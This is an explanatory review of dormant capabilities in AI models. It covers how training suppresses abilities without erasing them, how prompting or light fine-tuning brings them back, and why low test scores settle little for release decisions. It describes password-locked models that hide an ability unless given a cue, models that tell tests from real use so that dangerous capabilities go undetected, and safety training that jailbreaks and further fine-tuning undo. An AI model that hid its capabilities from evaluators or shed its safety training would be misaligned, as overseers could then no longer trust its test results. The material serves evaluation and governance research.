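# Dormant capabilities in AI models: how they are suppressed, how they return, and what governance should do about them

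## What it means for a model to have an ability it does not show

A dormant capability is an ability that an AI model already has the internal machinery for but does not show in ordinary use or testing. It may be dormant because nobody has asked for it, or because the developer trained the model to stop doing something and the training hid the ability without removing it. Changing the wording of a prompt, training the model further, or directly editing its internals can bring the ability back.

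Dormant capabilities matter most when a developer or regulator decides whether to release a model. That decision relies on tests, which record only what the model did under test conditions. If the model has abilities it did not show, the results can stop describing it accurately soon after release, and nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment because models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

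### How training puts abilities into a model

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and gives a score to every token that might come next. It computes these scores through many layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets them. It compares the model's predictions with the right answers and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

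As text passes through the layers, the units take on patterns of activity that depend on the text. Researchers call these patterns internal representations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed while people use the model. If a model has the ability to translate Welsh, that ability is therefore in its weights all the time, but a representation of a Welsh sentence forms only when the input contains one.

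Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers can filter the text, but they do not choose each ability the model learns. It picks up grammar, programming and abusive language together, because each helps it predict some part of the text. Everything after this is post-training, which uses far less computation. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others to make them more or less likely. Post-training therefore starts from a model that already has a great many abilities, and much of it consists of settling which of them appear. Bengio and colleagues note that developers often keep fine-tuning a model that is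 already in use.

### One ability, five cases

In the plainest case, a model shows an ability when asked to use it. For example, a user pastes in a Welsh letter and the model returns a good English translation.

A model may also have an ability that its prompts never call for. For example, a model that answers questions about parking permits for an English council may know other languages but never use them, because every question is in English. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, compare this situation to a bilingual person who normally speaks one language and uses the other when needed. A poorly worded prompt can also keep an ability from showing. Language models did badly on several tasks in a large benchmark, but their scores rose sharply when researchers asked them to write out their reasoning.

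Now suppose the council wants an English-only product, and the developer fine-tunes the model to reply that it cannot read Welsh. This is suppression, a change that stops a capability from showing but leaves its machinery in the weights.

In a stranger case, the model translates only when given a cue, such as a particular string of characters in the request, and otherwise behaves like a model that can't translate Welsh. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) built such models to test elicitation, meaning any effort to make a model show what it can do, by prompting, tools or training. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to bring out the locked ability without the cue.

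Last, the model may lack the ability to translate Welsh because its pretraining text contained no Welsh or anything close to it.

A capability is "dormant" if the model has it but does not show it, whether because nobody has asked for it, because the developer trained the model to decline, or because the model needs a cue. "Reactivation" is the return of a suppressed capability or behaviour, for whatever reason.

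A capability can fall between dormant and absent when a developer withholds it by removing its training data before or during pretraining. Imagine a model that has read no Welsh but plenty of Breton and Cornish and several histories of Celtic grammar. It fails at a task in Welsh, yet it may need only a little more training to succeed. Marosi and Antal (2026) give a real example in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained a small model on molecules written as lines of text, in a notation that uses digits to mark where a ring of atoms closes. They removed the training signal for those digits, and the model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps after they restored the signal, the probability was 0.36, because the model had learned most of what it needed from the rest of the data.

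### Why a low score settles so little

The suppressed model, the locked model, the model with no Welsh and the one that nearly learned it all fail when given the Welsh letter. An evaluator who sees only the four low scores cannot tell which model is which, because the models differ in their weights and the test measures only outputs.

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is using it on a given occasion. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* applies this distinction to AI. On their account, a model has a capability if there are conditions in which it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model tries to add, in their sense, if addition best explains its output, and no inner striving is required. An evaluator can check this by varying the question. A model that is really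 adding 23 and 34 should change its answer when 23 becomes 24, and keep it when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to print 57 whatever the question gets the original sum right but fails this check. By the same reasoning, a stock reply of "I cannot read Welsh" is not an attempt to translate, so it should not count as evidence that the model is unable to.

Suppose training worked so well that no prompt, however hostile, could get the model to attempt the task. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that this is a problem for the account. Their possible repair is to ask whether some action the model is likely to take would lead to success.

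An ability can also be defined by what is inside the model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) sets out the view that a model can add if any circuit within it can perform addition, even if that circuit is never active. Some evidence suggests that a model can have the internal means to do something before any prompt can activate them. Park and colleagues trained small image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which were not in the training set. For part of the training, prompts failed to produce small blue circles, but direct changes to the models' internal representations succeeded. These were toy models with only a few features to learn. In a large language model, finding the relevant circuit is a research project in itself. The definition would also count a circuit that nothing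 could ever activate.

### Acquisition cost as a yardstick

A more workable approach is to ask how much training a model needs before it succeeds. Harding and Sharadin suggest as much in a footnote: if a very small amount of fine-tuning gets a model to do something, that is indirect evidence that it had the ability already. To turn the idea into a measurement, fix a task and a level of skill, count the training data that the model needs to reach that level, and divide by what some reference model needs:

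acquisition cost = N(model) / N(reference)

Here N is a number of examples or tokens. A value near 1 means the model has no head start over the reference. A value near 0 means it has almost nothing left to learn compared with the reference.

The result then depends on the baseline. Marosi and Antal divide by the amount of data that a model of the same size needs when it starts from random weights. Anyone with enough computing power can reproduce that baseline. But a model with random weights has to learn everything, including what a word is, so the comparison reflects everything an able model has already learned. This effect can be large. Some of the chess models in the same study never received a training signal for replies to check, yet late in training they needed at most 7.5% of the data that a random start needed, although nobody had suppressed anything in them.

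Suppose that a model with random weights needs 10,000 translated sentences to reach a set level of Welsh, a capable model that never learned Welsh needs 4,000, and a model whose Welsh the developer suppressed needs 50. (These figures are invented, and a real random start would need vastly more.) The suppressed model needs 0.5% as many sentences as the random one, but some of that saving comes from general ability. The capable model without Welsh needs 40% as many as the random one, so general ability alone saves 6,000 sentences. The better evidence that the suppressed model's Welsh is dormant is that it needs only 1.25% as many sentences as the capable model without Welsh. Both models know English and have a general grasp of how languages work, so the remaining gap comes from the Welsh that the suppressed model kept.

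By the same comparison, a capability has been erased when regaining it takes about as much training as a comparable model would need to learn it for the first time. Suppose the developer tries a harsher method, and the model now needs 3,900 sentences to relearn Welsh. That is 97.5% of what the able model that never learned Welsh needs, so the Welsh is almost entirely gone. Comparing the model with the random start instead would give 39%, which would wrongly suggest that much of the Welsh had survived.

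A suppressed model might relearn a skill quickly simply because it learns everything quickly. Marosi and Antal tested this by training the same models on scrambled labels for the correct chess moves, a rule about as hard as the true one for a randomly initialised model. Their able models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the true one, so their advantage was specific to the skill. But these were again models that had never received the skill's own training signal. Training on related material can produce a skill-specific advantage, so the advantage does not by itself prove that a model ever had the skill. To show that, an evaluator needs to compare the suppressed model with an able model that never learned the skill. When Marosi and Antal made this comparison in chess, the models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times more data than those that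 had learned and then lost it, although both started from the same score.

More generally, starting scores are a poor guide to how much training a model will need. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of runs from a set of 207, all starting from models that scored near the floor. The starting scores correctly ranked which run in a pair needed more training 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

The ratio is hard to measure for commercial systems because its denominator comes from an equally able model that never had the skill. Researchers can easily make such a model in a laboratory study, but one almost never exists for a commercial system. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and no company is likely to train a second one just to leave out Welsh. For the largest models, researchers will usually have to estimate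 the denominator from smaller ones.

It also answers only one of two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether training hid an ability or destroyed it, which depends on the comparison with a model that never had it. The second is how easily a stranger could put the ability to use, which depends on the raw number of examples needed. For the second question, a nearly learned capability that needs 50 examples is as worrying as a suppressed one that needs 50.

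### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do at a stated level on a stated task, given a stated amount of help in bringing it out. A propensity is what a model tends to do. They need different measurements because more capability does not hurt performance on a task, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless model goes for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10, though both may be able to do the arithmetic. In the paper's experiments, capabilities and propensities together predicted success on tasks better than either did alone.

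Much post-training targets a model's propensities. Harding and Sharadin argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the outputs that people prefer, probably leaves a model's ability to write hate speech intact but makes it much less likely to try. They point out that this training changes the weights little compared with earlier training, that later fine-tuning easily undoes it, and that suitable prompts get round it. A developer may instead target knowledge, for instance through unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen facts or skills from a finished model. Suppressed behaviours and suppressed knowledge can both return, and the two are easy to confuse in a test. An evaluator testing for knowledge needs to find out whether the model can answer at all, given help, while one testing for a behaviour needs to know how often it occurs and on what inputs.

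The inputs matter because of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs on which developers trained or tested a model and those it later receives. A model that learned to decline a dangerous request in English may comply when the same request arrives in Welsh, even though its weights have not changed. Protection outside the model is weaker still, because anyone who obtains the weights can run them without it. Harding and Sharadin consider a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output before a user sees it. With that filter, the product as a whole cannot do the harmful thing, but the model inside it still can.

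## Abilities that pretraining leaves unused and light training brings out

A model can have dormant abilities that nobody tried to hide, because pretraining does not ensure that a plain request will bring out everything the model learned. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change a model very slightly, or sample far more answers than a user would, and find that it can do more than its ordinary scores suggested.

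### Hidden capabilities in concept space

Park and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2024 with the small image generators described above, which were trained without any small blue circles. They tracked each model in what they call concept space, a graph with one axis for each property of a picture. When the axes are colour and size, the four kinds of circle sit at the corners of a square, and a model's drawings trace a path across the square during training.

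At first, when asked for a small blue circle, the models drew one of the familiar circles. About 6,000 training steps in, the path turned sharply towards the missing corner, and from around then two techniques reliably produced small blue circles. One added the component for "blue" to the model's internal representation of the request, and the other specified a stronger blue than usual in the request itself. Neither technique helped before the turn, which suggests that the ability was absent until then and not just hard to reach. Ordinary prompts began to work at around 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in others.

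To find out what the models lacked in the meantime, the researchers took the component that converts requests into internal signals from a fully trained model and put it into earlier, partly trained versions. Those versions could then draw small blue circles from about the same training step at which the two techniques had started to work. Late training therefore mostly connected the prompt to an ability the model already had. With photographs of celebrities, that connection had not formed even after 2 million steps. Prompts for women in hats, a combination missing from the training set, still failed, but changing the internal representations worked.

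Something similar seems to happen in language models. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports an example in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Before any training on the task, the model's stated confidence already matched the uncertainty in its answers somewhat better than chance. The researchers then fine-tuned it on a game in which it only had to choose whether to answer a question or pass it on. Its stated confidence also became more accurate, although it never had to state its confidence in the game. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning connected an existing internal signal to a new output.

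### Why a tiny change can be enough

If an ability is in place and only the connection is weak, a very small change to the weights should bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tests this by treating elicitation as fine-tuning on a tight information budget. The researchers let training adjust only a few randomly chosen parameters, and compared the resulting score with those of the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one:

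gap recovered = (S(few) − S(pretrained)) / (S(full) − S(pretrained))

If the pretrained model scores 40% and full fine-tuning brings it to 80%, for instance, a restricted update that reaches 60% has recovered half the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered half the gap in the best cases, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share recovered. The pattern held across subjects, task formats, model sizes and model families, including models trained to reason at length. The researchers chose the parameters at random, so choosing them more carefully might reduce the number needed.

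An update to 100 parameters can select an ability that a model already has, but it can hardly contain a new one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, about as much as a short text message. Selecting one of 1,024 existing abilities takes 10 bits. But matching 10,000 Welsh words to their English equivalents takes more than 100,000 bits if the model has no information about which words match, even without any grammar. So if a 200-byte update makes a model fluent in Welsh, nearly all of its knowledge of Welsh must already have been in the other weights.

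Counting parameters gives only a ceiling on what training wrote into a model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to estimate how much useful information the model actually took from its training data:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓ₁ is the model's surprise, in bits, at the first training answer just before it trains on that answer, and so on up to the last of the n examples. L is the average surprise per answer on fresh test questions after training. The difference, called excess description length, is the surprise that training permanently removed. Suppose every answer is yes or no, so that a model that doesn't know the rule has one bit of surprise per answer. If it learns the rule after 5 examples and makes no more mistakes, its excess description length is about 5 bits, and if it needs 5,000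 examples, the figure is about 5,000 bits. If the answers are random, there is no rule to learn, and the figure is zero on average however long training lasts.

The paper's toy models show why bringing out an existing ability can take much less information than teaching a new one. A model that already has many candidate rules may need just one well-chosen example to determine which rule applies. A model that must learn 100 separate pieces of knowledge needs at least one example of each, which takes about 520 examples if they appear at random. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports the same contrast in real language models on tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large fraction of a model's best performance, while teaching a model something new to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

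Fast early gains can still mislead, because the model may only be learning the answer format. A model may score badly because it writes "The answer is 12" where the test expects "12", and a few training examples will fix that whether or not it can do the sums. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. Their measure also depends on the training method, so comparing two models means little unless both were trained the same way.

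### Facts that a model half knows

Facts are a harder test than skills, because a model can't use general ability to work out an arbitrary code it has never seen. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) used the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue that gives each medical sign or symptom an identifier. For example, ataxia, a loss of coordination, is HP:0001251. They asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B for 800 of these identifiers and scored its most likely answer to each. It got 22 right, or 2.8%.

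Next they drew 50 random samples from the model for each term and counted a fact as latent if at least one sample was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on all 800 pairs for 20 passes, and recall rose to 71.9%. The model learned latent facts faster, after 2.9 passes on average, compared with 11.4 for the rest. By the end it had learned 98.4% of the latent facts and 69.7% of the others. Latent facts that appeared in at least a tenth of the samples took 1.0 pass on average, while rarer ones took 3.4.

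Most of the rise from 2.8% to 71.9% probably came from fine-tuning teaching the model new facts rather than bringing out dormant knowledge. The two final rates average 71.9% only if about 8% of the facts were latent, so most of the improvement came from facts the model had shown no sign of knowing in 50 tries. Fifty samples could miss very weak knowledge, but new learning is the simpler explanation. The researchers also measured recall on the same pairs they used for training, so a model that memorised everything from scratch would have scored just as well.

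A second experiment, using terms from a catalogue of gene functions, separates the two better. The researchers trained the model on 400 terms and tested it on others they had held back. Of the 379 held-back terms that the model initially got wrong, it got 22 (5.8%) right at some point during training. These successes were concentrated among the few terms with latent knowledge, and terms without it hardly improved, so training on related facts mainly brought out what the model already half knew. Training also introduced errors. Of 43 identifiers that the model got right at the start, it got 24 wrong at some point during training.

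### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The largest argument about surfacing versus teaching abilities concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training used to turn language models into "reasoning" models. The model writes several attempts at a maths or programming problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less so. Scores rise sharply, but researchers disagree about whether the model has gained an ability or has only become more reliable at using one it already had.

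Much of the argument turns on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will almost always fail a test that allows one attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@k with a large k can therefore detect abilities that a model has but rarely shows.

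Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared how many problems models could solve in a given number of attempts before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models, which had not had this training, overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. In another run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training helps a model find solutions it could already reach but does not expand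 the range of problems it can solve.

Because 256 attempts leave plenty of room for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it could solve in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. The results were similar in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. They also found that distillation, which here means training a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@k at every number of attempts, so the measure can register new abilities.

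Training that changes very few parameters provides similar evidence. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family, adjusting only 13 parameters (26 bytes). Its score on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. Fine-tuning the same 13 parameters on worked solutions raised it only to 83%. Their explanation is that a reward conveys only whether an attempt was right, while fine-tuning on worked solutions also trains the model to reproduce a lot of incidental wording.

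One theory in the paper is that the knowledge was already in the model and training changed only its style, for example by making its answers longer. The GSM8K gain calls for some caution, because the paper also lists the untrained model at 88.2% under a different set-up. The average over six maths benchmarks is more convincing. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion were trained. All of this evidence comes from maths, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach equivalent performance, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

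The evidence that reinforcement learning creates new abilities comes mainly from models combining skills. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* that reinforcement learning expands a model's reasoning if it runs long enough. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the structure of solutions in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models handled more numbers than they had trained on and built expressions with structures absent from their training. They learned shallow, balanced expressions first and still struggled with some lopsided ones. A pass@k score would not show these patterns, because it records only whether at least one attempt reached the target.

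*Composition-RL* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which models trained on pairs of maths problems where the answer to one fed into the next. On chains of three, a model with 4 billion weights then averaged 69.4%, against 40.3% for one trained on ordinary single problems. Neither model had practised chains of three, so the gain is large for an unfamiliar kind of problem. But it is a gain in average accuracy, and a base model might already solve such chains once in a few hundred attempts. *OMEGA* (2025) also limits the claim, because reinforcement learning there strengthened individual skills but often failed to help models combine them. Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy mostly stayed near zero.

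By 2026 the argument had moved to the measure itself. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that training typically samples about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated chance of success is 1 in 8, which puts pass@256 at almost exactly 1. More training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's attempts more alike and so lower the score on other problems. In their experiments, training from the 5th pass through the data to the 20th raised single-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%. Overall pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model has improved on particular problems.

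Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times out of 256 became solvable during ordinary training, although more went from solvable to unsolvable. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves within a fixed number of attempts. It is weaker evidence of a new ability, because the base model could probably already solve some of these problems on rare attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will still fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

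Three other papers help explain the gains and the losses. When a model never solves a problem, ordinary reinforcement learning has no successful attempt to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum to get past that barrier. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves only rarely. With few samples, training can settle on a common wrong approach before a rare correct one turns up. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), a study of arithmetic, found that the gains came from changes to the model's final output probabilities, while its internal representations of reasoning errors changed little.

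On this evidence, most of the improvement on standard maths tests comes from surfacing existing abilities, and the best candidates for new abilities are new combinations of old skills. This may not hold for the longest training runs, since Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would eventually give a model abilities its base model lacks. The disagreement is also partly about what counts as new. If a model finds a solution once in a thousand attempts, a researcher who samples ten thousand times will see an existing ability, while a user who asks once would see a later success as a new one. A better test would be how much training the model needs to acquire the ability, but these studies did not compare their base models with equally able models that lacked the skill.

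Training meant only to improve a model can also unintentionally suppress a rare but correct approach, making it so unlikely that it no longer appears in 256 attempts.

### Structure that researchers found but could not release

So far, a small change has usually been enough to get a model to use mechanisms it had left unused. *Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) reports a case where a small change was not enough. Xun fixed the success criteria and the wording of the possible conclusions before collecting the data, which makes the negative result harder to dismiss.

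The model was tiny, with 25.7 million weights. Its task was to predict, from observed data, what would happen if someone changed one of the variables. In some problems, the correlation in the data and the true causal effect point in opposite directions. On new problems of this kind, the model's predictions followed the correlation. Yet a probe, a small separate predictor trained on the model's internal states, could recover the causal structure. Xun calls this suppression, though nobody had trained the model to hide anything.

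Xun first looked for where the unused structure sat. Copying in internal activity from a matched version of the same problem that did not mislead the model reproduced, on average, 89% of the change in behaviour from blanking out the misleading evidence. This worked only because Xun already had the matched version. In practice, a system would have to recognise by itself when the model needed help and construct the correction from the problem alone.

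Both steps failed. The detector had looked faultless in calibration, but it missed all 2,400 cases that needed correction and fired in about 7% of cases that did not. Xun then removed the detector and applied the correction every time, pushing either in a fixed direction or in one computed for each problem. The model's constant bias towards the misleading answer fell from 0.38 to 0.26, still far above the target of 0.08. The correction also weakened the model's response to real causal effects, from 0.82 to 0.57 on a scale where 1 is ideal. Computing a direction for each problem gave almost the same results as using a fixed one.

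A similar push towards "blue" had worked well in Park and colleagues' image models, so a method that works in one model may not work in another. A probe that can read some information also doesn't show that the model can use it. Still, the negative result is narrow. It concerns one small model on an artificial task, only 48 of 608 candidate problems qualified for the copying experiment, and Xun tried only simple pushes at one location. Xun also never changed the model's weights, so the experiment did not test whether a little fine-tuning would have released the causal structure, as it released so much in larger models.

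## What changes inside a model when training suppresses a behaviour

Training a model to stop a behaviour might remove the mechanism that produces it, or it might leave that mechanism working and change what happens to its output. It is hard to tell which happened in a large language model, because nobody has a complete list of its mechanisms. Researchers have therefore studied suppression in small models whose structure they know, either because they built it in or because they designed the training data.

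### A thin wrapper over working machinery

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) took models that could count how often the letter a appears in a string and fine-tuned them to count b instead. They made some of these models with Tracr, which converts a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so they knew exactly which parts of those models did the counting. Other models, with about 3 million weights, learned to count through ordinary training on strings from an artificial grammar.

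In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a. This planted shortcut let a model get the right answer by counting the a's, as before, and adding one. A model that had barely practised counting b's during pretraining learned to do this. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, it gave the right number of b's for every test string that followed the pattern and for no others. When the prompt asked for the number of a's, it was right at most 17.5% of the time. Someone who tested it only on strings like the training data would conclude that it had lost the ability to count a's and learned to count b's instead.

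Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper. If the old ability produces f(x) for a string x, the fine-tuned model answers g(f(x)), where g is a small transformation in the later layers. In this example, f counts the a's in x and g adds one.

If this account is right, removing g should bring the old answers back. The researchers deleted the neurons (individual units in the network) whose removal would most reduce the error on counting a's. After they deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the model could count a's again, and its accuracy on the new task fell correspondingly. In a Tracr model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on the old task by over 60%. Deleting parts is very unlikely to create a counting mechanism, so most of the original mechanism must have survived the fine-tuning. Simple probes could also still recover the number of a's from the model's internal states.

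Further training also restored the old ability, though it took longer than the "only a few gradient steps" described in the paper's abstract. In the counting experiments, models trained to count both letters in pretraining needed 100 to 1,000 steps, while those with very little pretraining on b needed about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count b but not a needed 4,500, so in the slowest case the surviving mechanisms reduced the training needed by only a third.

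The models in these runs were learning a new task, and nobody had tried to remove their ability to do the old one, so Jain and colleagues also deliberately trained models to answer wrongly, giving the number of b's whenever the prompt asked for the number of a's. Probes could still recover the number of a's, and these models relearned to report it faster than the comparison models did. Suppression could also depend on the wording of the request. In one experiment, the models had learned several codes for the same counting task, but fine-tuning used only one of them. Models with enough earlier practice at counting b's still counted a's perfectly when given the other codes.

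Because counting letters is very different from writing prose, the researchers ran a similar test on models with 91 million weights. These models had trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and could write stories with requested features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a plot twist. The researchers fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. In one version, they removed every story with a twist from the data and added the instruction "Twist" to stories without one, which trained the model to ignore the request.

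The control was another model, pretrained on stories without any twists. Both the control and the fine-tuned models, which had learned to ignore the request for a twist, started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the fine-tuned models were at 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), and the control was at 31%. After 300 steps, the fine-tuned models were at 81% or 69% and the control was at 44%, though it caught up by 3,000 steps. Nearly all the percentages in the results are sixteenths, which suggests that each rests on as few as 16 stories, so the individual figures are rough. However, the models' prediction error on stories with twists shows the same pattern. Within 30 to 300 steps, it dropped in the fine-tuned models to a level that the control never reached.

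*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) reports a similar change in models trained to refuse unsafe requests. Fine-tuning changed the weights in only a few directions, which affected how the models processed unsafe inputs but had almost no effect on safe ones. Making this change larger in a weakly trained model made it more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safety training.

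But the mechanism did not always survive fine-tuning. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a Tracr model at a high learning rate, they damaged its counting mechanism, and further training did not restore it. The rate that caused damage depended on the task. In a model that relied on sorting letters, a hundredth of that rate was enough to disrupt the mechanism.

### Fast suppression and slow loss

The wrapper account does not establish how long the machinery lasts if training continues. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) answers this question for a small model by tracking its behaviour and internal representations separately over up to 10 million fine-tuning steps.

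The data came from the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar that builds each sequence as an upside-down tree. A rule replaces the symbol at the top with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four rounds there are 16 symbols in a row. The language model receives only this last row. There are 24 different symbols, and in the main experiment each could be replaced by any of six pairs. The six pairs are synonyms, like "buy" and "purchase". No two symbols share a pair, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the last row to the one tree that produced it.

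Luo and colleagues trained a model with 12.6 million weights on this grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of each symbol's six pairs. Each sequence involves 15 choices of rule, so deleting half the rules cut the number of possible sequences from about 11 trillion to about 344 million. The fine-tuning data left out the deleted rules, but nothing in the fine-tuning penalised them directly.

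To measure behaviour, the researchers had the model generate sequences and identified the rules it used. At the start, half of these were rules that the fine-tuning data left out, as expected (1 − 3/6 = 1/2). This share quickly fell to near zero at every level of the tree.

To measure what remained inside, they compared the model's representations of two sequences, x and x′, that were identical except that x′ contained one deleted pair in place of a synonym:

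q = average of [ĥ(x) · ĥ(x′)] / d

Here ĥ is the model's internal representation near the end of the sequence, a list of d = 512 numbers that the researchers first put on a common scale. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and averaging the products gives a value near 1 if the model represents both sequences the same way. The researchers also measured the overlap when the new pair stood for a different symbol, as a lower reference point.

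The overlap q stayed near 1 long after the model had stopped using the deleted rules, and began to drop towards the reference only after orders of magnitude more training. In the meantime, the model could still interpret the deleted rules. When a sequence used them early on but called for a permitted ending, the model predicted the ending about as well as possible, and this ability declined only when q did. However, prompting did not restore the old behaviour. Given a first half full of deleted rules, the model interpreted it correctly but used permitted rules for nearly all of the second half.

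Rules nearer the top of the tree took longer to disappear from the model's writing:

suppression time ∝ m_keep^(l/2)

In this formula, m_keep is the number of pairs each symbol keeps, and l is the level, from 1 for the rules that produce the visible symbols to 4 for the top rule. With three pairs kept, the relative times are about 1.7, 3, 5.2 and 9, so the top rule should take about five times as long to suppress as the bottom ones.

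Luo and colleagues trace this to the strength of the training signal. The initial signal on the model's output is proportional to the gap between the probabilities it learned in pretraining and those that fit the new data. At the bottom level, each symbol has about six possible partners, each with probability 1/6. After the deletion, three of them should have probability 1/3 and the other three zero, so each probability must change by 1/6. Higher up, many different chains of rules lead to any visible symbol and the deletions partly cancel out, so the gap is smaller and takes longer to close. Strictly, this argument works only for the bottom level, and why the formula also fits the higher levels is an open problem.

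From the second level of rules up, each further level takes about six times as much pretraining data to learn as the one below, but only about 1.7 times as long to suppress. Luo and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning reuses the hierarchy that pretraining built instead of learning it again.

### Why the learning rate matters so much

Suppression and loss respond differently to the learning rate, η. The researchers used Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates so that each one moves a weight by roughly η, however large or small the error signal is. How far the weight gets then depends on whether successive updates agree. If they all point the same way, the distances add up. If their directions are random, most of the movement cancels out, and the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps, t:

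steady push: distance ≈ η × t, so the time to cover a given distance is ∝ 1/η

random drift: distance ≈ η × √t, so the time to cover a given distance is ∝ 1/η²

Every batch of training data lacks the deleted rules, so training steadily pushes the model to stop using them. Once it has stopped, further training on the same data does not, on average, either preserve or destroy the mechanism for reading those rules. But each batch is a random sample, so the weights keep changing slightly at random, and these changes accumulate and slowly degrade the mechanism.

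Suppose, using invented figures, that at some learning rate training suppresses a behaviour in 1,000 steps and destroys the underlying representations in 1 million. At a learning rate ten times lower, suppression takes 10 times as many steps (10,000), and destroying the representations takes 100 times as many (100 million). A fine-tuning run of 2 million steps would therefore destroy the representations at the first rate but leave them almost intact at the second, although the model would have stopped showing the behaviour long before the end of either run.

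Luo and colleagues tested the two laws at three learning rates spanning a tenfold range. The suppression curves lined up when they rescaled time by η, and the curves for q lined up with η². They also tested whether the representations decayed because training kept pushing down rules that the model already avoided. They made training ignore any wrong symbol once the model rated it about 3,000 times less likely than its top choice. The suppression levelled off, as intended, but the representations decayed just as before, so random drift is the better explanation.

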